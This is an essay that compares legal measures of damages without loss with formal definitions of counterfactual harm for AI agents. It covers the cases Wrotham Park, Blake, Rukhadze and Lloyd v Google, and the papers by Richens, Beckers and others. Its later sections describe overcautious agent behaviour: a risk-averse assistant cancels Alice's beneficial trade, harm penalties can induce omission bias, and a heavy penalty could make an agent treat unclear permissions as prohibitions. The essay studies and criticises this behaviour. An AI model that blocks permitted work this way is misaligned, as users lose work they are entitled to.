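### A fee for permission

Lord Shaw thought that a man who borrowed someone else's horse should pay more than a token sum. He distinguished restoring what a claimant has lost from charging a "price or hire" for the use of another person's property. The UK Supreme Court discussed his reasoning in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018).

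In one patent case, the defendants had sold some of their infringing machines in a territory where the patent's owners could not have traded, and would have sold them even without the infringing part. The owners had lost no sales there but still recovered damages. Courts likewise charge trespassers what a reasonable person would have paid to use the land, even if the trespass has not reduced its value. Lawyers call these sums user damages.

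*Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974) extended the idea to a restriction on building. A developer built houses without a neighbouring estate's approval, which a covenant required. The houses did not reduce the estate's value, and the judge was unwilling to order their demolition. According to *Supreme Court delivers key judgment*, a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the judge instead awarded what the developer would reasonably have paid for release from the covenant. He set this at 5 per cent of the developer's expected profit of £50,000, or £2,500.

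The baseline here is an imaginary negotiation. The judge assumed that the estate would have accepted a reasonable offer, although it would in fact have refused any offer. This closely resembles what Teng calls a curated counterfactual, because the law assumes a bargain that the parties would never have made.

In *One Step*, Karen Morris-Garner sold her half of a business that supported young people leaving care for £3.15 million and promised not to compete with it for three years. Eight months later her new company began competing in the same areas. She and a former manager of the old business eventually sold the new company for £12.8 million. An accountant for the old business put its lost profits at £3.4 million to £4.6 million. Another estimated that a reasonable fee for releasing the defendants from their promises would have been £5.6 million to £6.3 million.

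The lower courts let the business claim the fee, partly because its loss was hard to prove. The UK Supreme Court reversed this. West (2018), in *Supreme Court curtails negotiating damages*, explains that the court limited such awards to breaches of obligations that protect an asset with economic value. The promise not to compete did not qualify, so the business had to prove its loss in the ordinary way. Courts can still award a fee in place of an injunction.

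Lord Reed rejected the argument that the fee was easier to estimate, because the calculation of the fee started from the estimates of lost business. A fee agreed in advance would also have covered the risk that the competition might do more damage than it did. The Court of Appeal had not seen this as an obstacle, but Lord Reed suggested it was a reason to refuse the fee. He seems right where the ordinary loss can be estimated. The distinction between protecting an asset and merely promising not to compete is harder to defend, because the buyer of the shares would surely have paid less without the promise.

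### The defendant's profits

George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs in 1990, breaking a promise never to disclose official information. The information was no longer secret by then, so the Crown could not show any loss. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords nevertheless ordered an account of profits, which makes the defendant hand over what he has gained. The Crown could therefore claim the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed Blake.

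The judges said this remedy for breach of contract should be exceptional. The claimant usually needs a legitimate interest in stopping the defendant from profiting. The trial judge in *One Step* refused to order it.

Ripstein describes gain-based damages as putting the defendant, not the claimant, back in the position he would have been in without the wrong. In *Rukhadze*, the UK Supreme Court refused to make that comparison for fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who owe someone else a duty of loyalty. The defendants had taken over their firms' work of recovering a rich Georgian businessman's scattered assets after his death, and made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, and they had to pay the other $134 million.

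The defendants argued that they should not have to pay if they could have made the same profit without breaking their duties. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Briggs, for the majority, rejected this because the profits belonged to the firms from the moment the defendants received them. On his view, handing them over is a duty in itself rather than a remedy for another wrong, so there is no loss to trace back to a breach. He also thought the certainty of having to pay helps fiduciaries resist temptation.

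The rule goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child, and the landlord refused to renew it for the child's benefit. The trustee then took a new lease for himself and had to hand over the profits, although the child could never have had the lease.

The profit must still have some link to the defendant's position. In the full judgment, the UK Supreme Court gives the example of a car company director, who can keep what he wins betting on horses, while a racing stable director cannot if he uses what he learns at work to bet without the company's consent. The court looks at how the defendant made the money, not at how else he might have made it.

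All seven judges agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Lord Leggatt thought that a but-for test, using his smallest lawful change, did apply and that the claimants met it. Lord Burrows thought that a court should not consider what the defendants might have earned lawfully. In *Rukhadze* (2025), a note written on the day of the judgment, Stevens calls the result clearly right and prefers Lord Briggs's analysis. In *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, Wilde questions the approach and, at least in part, the outcome.

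Deterrence is a good reason for the strict rule, because a director who could always keep what he might have earned honestly would risk less by being disloyal. But the rule left the defendants with only about $45 million, when the half share that the parties would most likely have agreed on without any breach was worth about $90 million.

| Award | Baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal damages | None | £1 each in *Lumba* |
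| Vindicatory damages | None; the sum reflects the importance of the right and the gravity of the breach | £500 or £1,000 each, proposed in *Lumba* |
| Hypothetical fee | A reasonable bargain that the parties never made | £2,500 in *Wrotham Park* |
| Account of profits for breach of contract | The defendant's position without the gains from the breach | About £90,000 in *Blake* |
| Account of a fiduciary's profits | None; the court asks only whether the profit came from the fiduciary's position | $134 million in *Rukhadze* |

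### What such damages are for

Robert Stevens, a law professor at Oxford, has a more general explanation of damages without loss. Fell and Field, in *The Actual Loss Illusion* (2024), summarise his view that some damages substitute for the right itself. In later work he describes them as compensation for the wrong rather than for the loss it caused. On this view, the owner of the horse would receive the value of the right to decide who rides it. The theory also fits *Coles v Hetherton*, in which the owner of a dented car could recover the fall in its value even if someone later destroyed the car.

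The theory that damages replace the right fits *Lumba* badly. On that theory, four years of liberty should be worth more than £1, whatever the government would otherwise have done. Someone who accepts it therefore has good reason to think that the dissenters' figures were too low.

Ripstein starts from the idea that a right survives its violation. People have a right to certain means, such as their bodies and property, and to decide how to use them. Wrecking a bicycle destroys the bicycle but not the owner's right to have it, and damages give back the means that the right secured. Ripstein says that damages make it as if the wrong had never happened, but this describes what the parties owe each other and does not mean that money undoes suffering. He also rejects the view that damages are a price for breaking the rules, since paying for an injury does not make it permissible.

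This explains why the person who cuts across the lawn commits a wrong and a competitor who takes a shop's customers does not, even though only the shop suffers a loss. It is less helpful for deciding how much to award. The owner of the horse has it back, so a court still needs a reason to charge for the ride and a way to set the charge.

Fell and Field go further and deny that the law really aims to compensate for actual loss. They argue that remoteness, mitigation, insurance and many other rules mean claimants seldom or never receive exactly what they lost. In *Sharman v Evans* (1977), the High Court of Australia held that a woman paralysed in all four limbs could recover the cost of living in hospital with occasional stays at home, but not the much higher cost of full-time care at home. The court thought the benefits of living at home did not justify the extra expense.

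In 1916, the Privy Council awarded a seller more than his loss. The buyer had refused to complete a purchase of shares after their price fell. Suppose the contract price was 100, the market price on the day of the breach was 80, and the seller later sold the shares for 110. The seller recovers 20, even though he received 10 more from the later sale than the buyer had promised.

Fell and Field regard the rules that produce such results as the true explanation of the awards, not as exceptions to a principle of actual loss. They warn that belief in the principle leads judges to invent strained arguments about causation instead of giving their real reasons. *The New Flamenco*, in which the judges held that the breach had not caused the sale of the ship, supports that warning. But calling actual loss an illusion seems an exaggeration, because a court must work out what difference the wrong made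 before it can exclude remote losses or ignore insurance money, and in many ordinary cases no special rule changes the figure much.

Defenders of the ordinary rule reply that damages without loss are not compensation. Teng argues that if the claimant would have suffered the same detriment anyway, an award for it leaves the claimant better off because of the wrong. He cites the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thought that compensation without loss was close to a contradiction in terms. This seems right about the meaning of the word, but such awards could still be justified on other grounds, such as deterring disloyalty or charging for the use of property.

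### Four million iPhone users

*Lloyd v Google* (2021) shows why the justification matters when a wrong affects millions of people slightly. Google secretly tracked people who used the Safari browser on their iPhones in 2011 and 2012. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million users in England and Wales. He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

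In Lloyd v Google, Lloyd claimed the same sum for everyone he represented, on the ground that each had lost control of their data. He did so because proving each person's financial loss or distress would have cost far too much. The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the claim proceed. The Data Protection Act 1998 gave people compensation for damage caused by a breach, and the judges held that "damage" meant financial loss or distress, not the breach itself.

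Lloyd's claim for a hypothetical fee also failed. Since he offered no evidence about individuals, the court could consider only what was true of every member of the group. The group included people about whom Google might have collected almost nothing, and nobody would have paid a fee for permission to collect so little.

English judges do award damages for losing control of private information under a separate tort, misuse of private information. Victims of newspaper phone hacking have recovered such damages without having to prove distress. But that tort normally requires evidence about each person's reasonable expectation of privacy, and Lloyd was trying to avoid having to provide individual evidence. The iPhone users could still sue one by one, but few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a few hundred pounds. Deterrence in such cases is therefore left mainly to regulators. In 2012, for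 example, Google agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty in the United States over its tracking of Safari users.

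## What the legal rules suggest for limits on harm by artificial agents

An artificial agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as trading shares or deleting files. A designer who tells one not to harm people has to choose a baseline for measuring harm, much as a court does. Whether the developer must pay for the damage is a separate question. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposed the first formal definition of harm based on causal models, starting from the counterfactual account that Feinberg defended.

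### Two formal definitions

Their definition compares the agent's action a with a default action d, which the designer chooses. Let y be the actual outcome, y* an outcome the default action might have led to, and U how well off the affected person is. Then

harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y)}

where the sum covers every possible y*, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The difference inside the brackets is the familiar K − N, the position without the wrong less the actual position. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so a chance of leaving someone better off does not cancel a chance of leaving them worse off.

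Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if the default action is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
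| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

An agent that only maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues instead subtract λ × harm from the agent's score, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Ordinary caution cannot replace this comparison. In another of their examples, a risk-averse assistant manages Alice's $80 investment in shares. It would shrink or cancel the investment instead of making a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, because it treats market losses she would have suffered anyway as if it had caused them. A court would make the same mistake if it held someone who burned a trader's goods liable for a later fall in their price.

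Under the definition, the designer chooses the default action. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo and negligent care with standard care. For a bystander who owes the patient nothing, the default is to do nothing, so a bystander who does nothing causes zero harm by construction. Similarly, Alice does not harm Bob by declining to give him golf clubs, but a shop assistant harms him by withholding clubs he has paid for. These choices closely follow the legal baselines, including the expectation baseline for the paid-for clubs.

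*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On this account, an action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation is to change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives without the heart attack, so by this test the heart attack caused his death.

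They also discuss a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would then have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. As in *Robbins*, the answer depends on what the defendant could have done instead.

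Each side offers a case that is awkward for the other. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default here is no treatment. In their own example, an officer leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. On the causal definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him.

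Lawyers might see less of a conflict, because they treat causation and damages as separate questions. Wright's test for causation resembles the causal definition, and the comparison used to set damages resembles the comparison with a default action. In *Dillon*, for example, the company's wire had killed the boy, but the company might still owe little for his death. A designer could likewise use both measures, the first to determine what an agent caused and the second to determine what difference it made.

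### Rankings, penalties and fixed defaults

Comparing actions two at a time can produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) prove this with a hypothetical example of three tuberculosis treatments, whose outcomes they rank from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Less good outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent TB (4), for 5/6 |
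| Strong antibiotics | TB resistant to strong drugs (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | TB resistant to weak drugs (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. An agent that starts with no treatment and switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

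The circle arises because this measure counts the people who lose but ignores how much they lose. If the agent switches only when expected gains exceed expected losses, every switch raises average welfare, so no series of switches can lead back to the start. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average welfare alone, which also avoids the circle. But that comparison cannot distinguish between the two treatments that each save 80 patients, and the need to distinguish them was the reason for defining harm.

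Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar penalty to agents that learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The penalty is a multiple of the harm rate, the probability that the chosen action leaves the person worse off than a reference action. In their small example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Always operating gives the best total outcome, 30, but does harm in half the cases. Operating only the first time lowers the total to 29 and reduces the harm to a quarter of cases.

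On data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, an agent trained without the penalty reached an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. In one setting with the penalty, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 0.081, so the agent gave up about 16 per cent of the benefit to avoid about 70 per cent of the harm. But Li and colleagues had to assume how each patient's outcomes under different drugs are related, because researchers can observe each patient's outcome under only one of them.

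Limits on harm also have to stop the agent's operator from choosing a convenient default after the fact. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes an insurance scheme that charges an agent for the extra risk of each action over a safe default, which a contract fixes in advance. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to record the proposed change without making it. The agent has a risk budget, and if an action might exceed it, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. The default resembles Lord Leggatt's smallest lawful change because it keeps the action's purpose while reducing its outside effects, but the parties agree on it before anything goes wrong.

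### A file that was about to disappear

Suppose an agent, without permission, deletes a file worth 100 to its owner a minute before another program would have deleted it. The other program might be malicious software or a routine clean-up job that the owner set up and forgot. The first three rows below are inferences from the English cases, and the others apply the formal definitions.

| Comparison | The other deletion would have been innocent | The other deletion would have been wrongful |
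|---|---|---|
| Position just before the deletion | 100 | 100 |
| What would really have happened to the file | 0 | 0 |
| The rule in *Baker* and *Jobling* | 0 | 100 |
| Richens and colleagues, default of leaving the file alone | 0 | 0 |
| The same, ignoring the agent's effect on the other program | 100 | 100 |
| Beckers and colleagues, default of having the file | Harm | Harm |

Only the *Baker* and *Jobling* row changes depending on whether the other deletion was wrongful, because only that row's baseline excludes other people's wrongs. The second row counts only the file and leaves out any claim its owner might otherwise have had against whoever ran the malicious program.

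Richens and colleagues use the fifth row for a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. To measure what a robbery does in itself, they leave out effects that pass through other agents' behaviour, wrongful or not. They do not offer a general rule for when to do this, and Beckers and colleagues object that it gives the modeller too much freedom. The legal rule is narrower and at least specifies which behaviour to leave out.

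### Possible lessons for designers

The case for excluding others' wrongs from the baseline seems stronger for software than for people. If two copies of the same agent are both about to delete a file, each can correctly calculate that the file would have been deleted anyway. Neither does any harm under the ordinary comparison with what would have happened otherwise, yet the owner loses the file. Copies of one model are likely to behave alike, so this could happen often.

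The exclusion can't be absolute, though. Richens and colleagues judge that a thief who takes $1 from Bob before a better thief can take $2 does harm, but that a person who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture does not. The two cases have the same causal structure. A security agent that deletes one infected file to save the rest is more like the second case. A designer would therefore need an exception for agents protecting the owner. Since the causal structure is the same, the exception would have to depend on what the owner has authorised.

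The law also suggests setting the default by the agent's role. If the default is always to do nothing, an agent that watches hospital monitors counts as doing no harm when it ignores an alarm. Its default should be to alert a nurse, just as a court compares a lifeguard who does nothing with one who attempts the rescue. An agent that writes advertisements needs no such duty. Even without a special role, an agent can make matters worse by displacing other help, for example if the hospital ends its night rounds because the agent is watching.

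Designers could also count violations that cause no loss. If the clean-up job would have removed the file anyway, the harm may be zero, but the agent still acted without the owner's permission. The same is true of an agent that reads private messages and never uses them. By analogy with nominal damages, designers could record the violation separately instead of inventing a small loss. Checking whether the agent had permission is also usually easier than working out what would otherwise have happened. It is harder to decide how heavily to penalise a violation. If the penalty is as trivial to the agent as the £1 awards in *Lumba* were to the government, the agent will hardly avoid violations, but too heavy a penalty could make it treat every unclear permission as a prohibition and get little done.

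### Proposals to make agents follow the law

Some researchers want agents to follow legal rules directly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. Under one approach, an agent obeys the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not they legally apply to AI. For example, an agent marketing a product would make no fraudulent claims, and a diagnostic system would meet the medical standard of care. As Kolt and colleagues describe it, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues' 2025 work on law-following AI goes further and proposes changing the law to place duties on AI systems themselves.

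The main argument for these proposals is that law has more legitimacy, because democratic institutions make it in public, whereas companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow. Kolt and colleagues regard the law as a minimum that other safeguards should supplement, and they accept that concepts such as intent may not suit AI. They also note that someone must decide which country's law an agent follows. That choice would matter for rescue, because an agent that followed the English rule for bystanders could ignore an emergency in which German law would require a person to help.

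In an informal 2026 test, four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4) gave advice on five everyday situations. Each model answered an open question and a version that asked it to consider only negligence law, 100 times each. Scores ran from 1 (advising against the plan) to 5 (approving it). Mentioning negligence lowered the average score by 0.58. For example, Claude's average for throwing bags of broken glass into a shared dumpster fell from 4 to 1, because it considered the danger to refuse workers only when the question mentioned the law.

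In one scenario, lightning has left a tree leaning towards a neighbour's house, and the user is afraid to go outside. All four models fully approved of staying in. When asked only about negligence, they cited the rule that there is no duty to rescue, but their average scores fell slightly, to between 4.4 and 4.9. The rule is correct but does little to protect the neighbour, whom the user could warn by telephone. The test measured advice rather than actions, and Claude itself did most of the scoring, using examples the tester had graded by hand.

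In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measure omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever its result. Each of their 218 dilemmas has two versions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. If a model answers "no" to both asking and objecting, the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second, so the model is choosing inaction rather than an outcome.

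The eight models Lee and colleagues tested, all well behind today's best, did this in 6 to 55 per cent of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. The larger of two Llama 3.1 versions did it in 11 per cent of dilemmas and the smaller in 49 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but chose action both times in 23 per cent of cases, so its low rate alone does not make it the least biased. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30 per cent on these but only 12 per cent on the ones they left out, so the figures do not show how often models favour inaction in general.

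The deer example also shows a problem with using "do nothing" as the default action. Richens and colleagues' formula assigns no harm to an action that matches the default, so the driver who stays silent scores zero in both versions. A harm penalty with that default could therefore give an agent an omission bias it did not have before.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A court assesses harm after it has happened, but a limit on an agent has to guide its choice beforehand. If the file is worth 100 and the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another program will delete it anyway, the expected harm from deleting it is 90, even if the other program would in fact have deleted it a minute later. The agent's uncertainty therefore removes much of the problem of overtaking events, which remains mainly for agents that know, or claim to know, what others are about to do.

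An agent that subtracts λ × harm from its score will still destroy someone's file if it expects to gain enough. A liability rule has the same weakness, but the owner would at least receive damages, whereas the penalty only lowers the agent's score. For deliberate interference with someone's property, a property rule seems the better model, so the agent should have to get the owner's permission first.

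Courts set the baseline with hindsight and with evidence from two opposing parties. An agent would have to estimate it alone, often in seconds and with nobody to contradict it. Outsiders may not be able to check the estimate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI system's own view of the harm its decisions do cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. These difficulties are a reason to borrow the courts' habit of resolving some doubts against the wrongdoer. An agent deciding whether to delete a file, for example, could assume that the file would otherwise survive unless it has good evidence to the contrary.

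Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that human law did not develop with artificial agents in mind. For example, Lord Hoffmann defended the absence of a duty to rescue partly because a duty to help restricts people's liberty. This reason may not apply to an agent that runs on someone's behalf, since it has no obvious plans of its own to interrupt. Giving a warning may also take it almost no effort.

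An open-ended duty to prevent harm would threaten other people's liberty, because it would give an agent reason to read everyone's messages and override their decisions. The agent's user would also pay for the time it spent, and thousands of copies might notice the same emergency and all call an ambulance. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. An agent that comes across a serious danger during its work should tell someone who can help, unless somebody already has. Vermont law already requires rather more than this of human bystanders.
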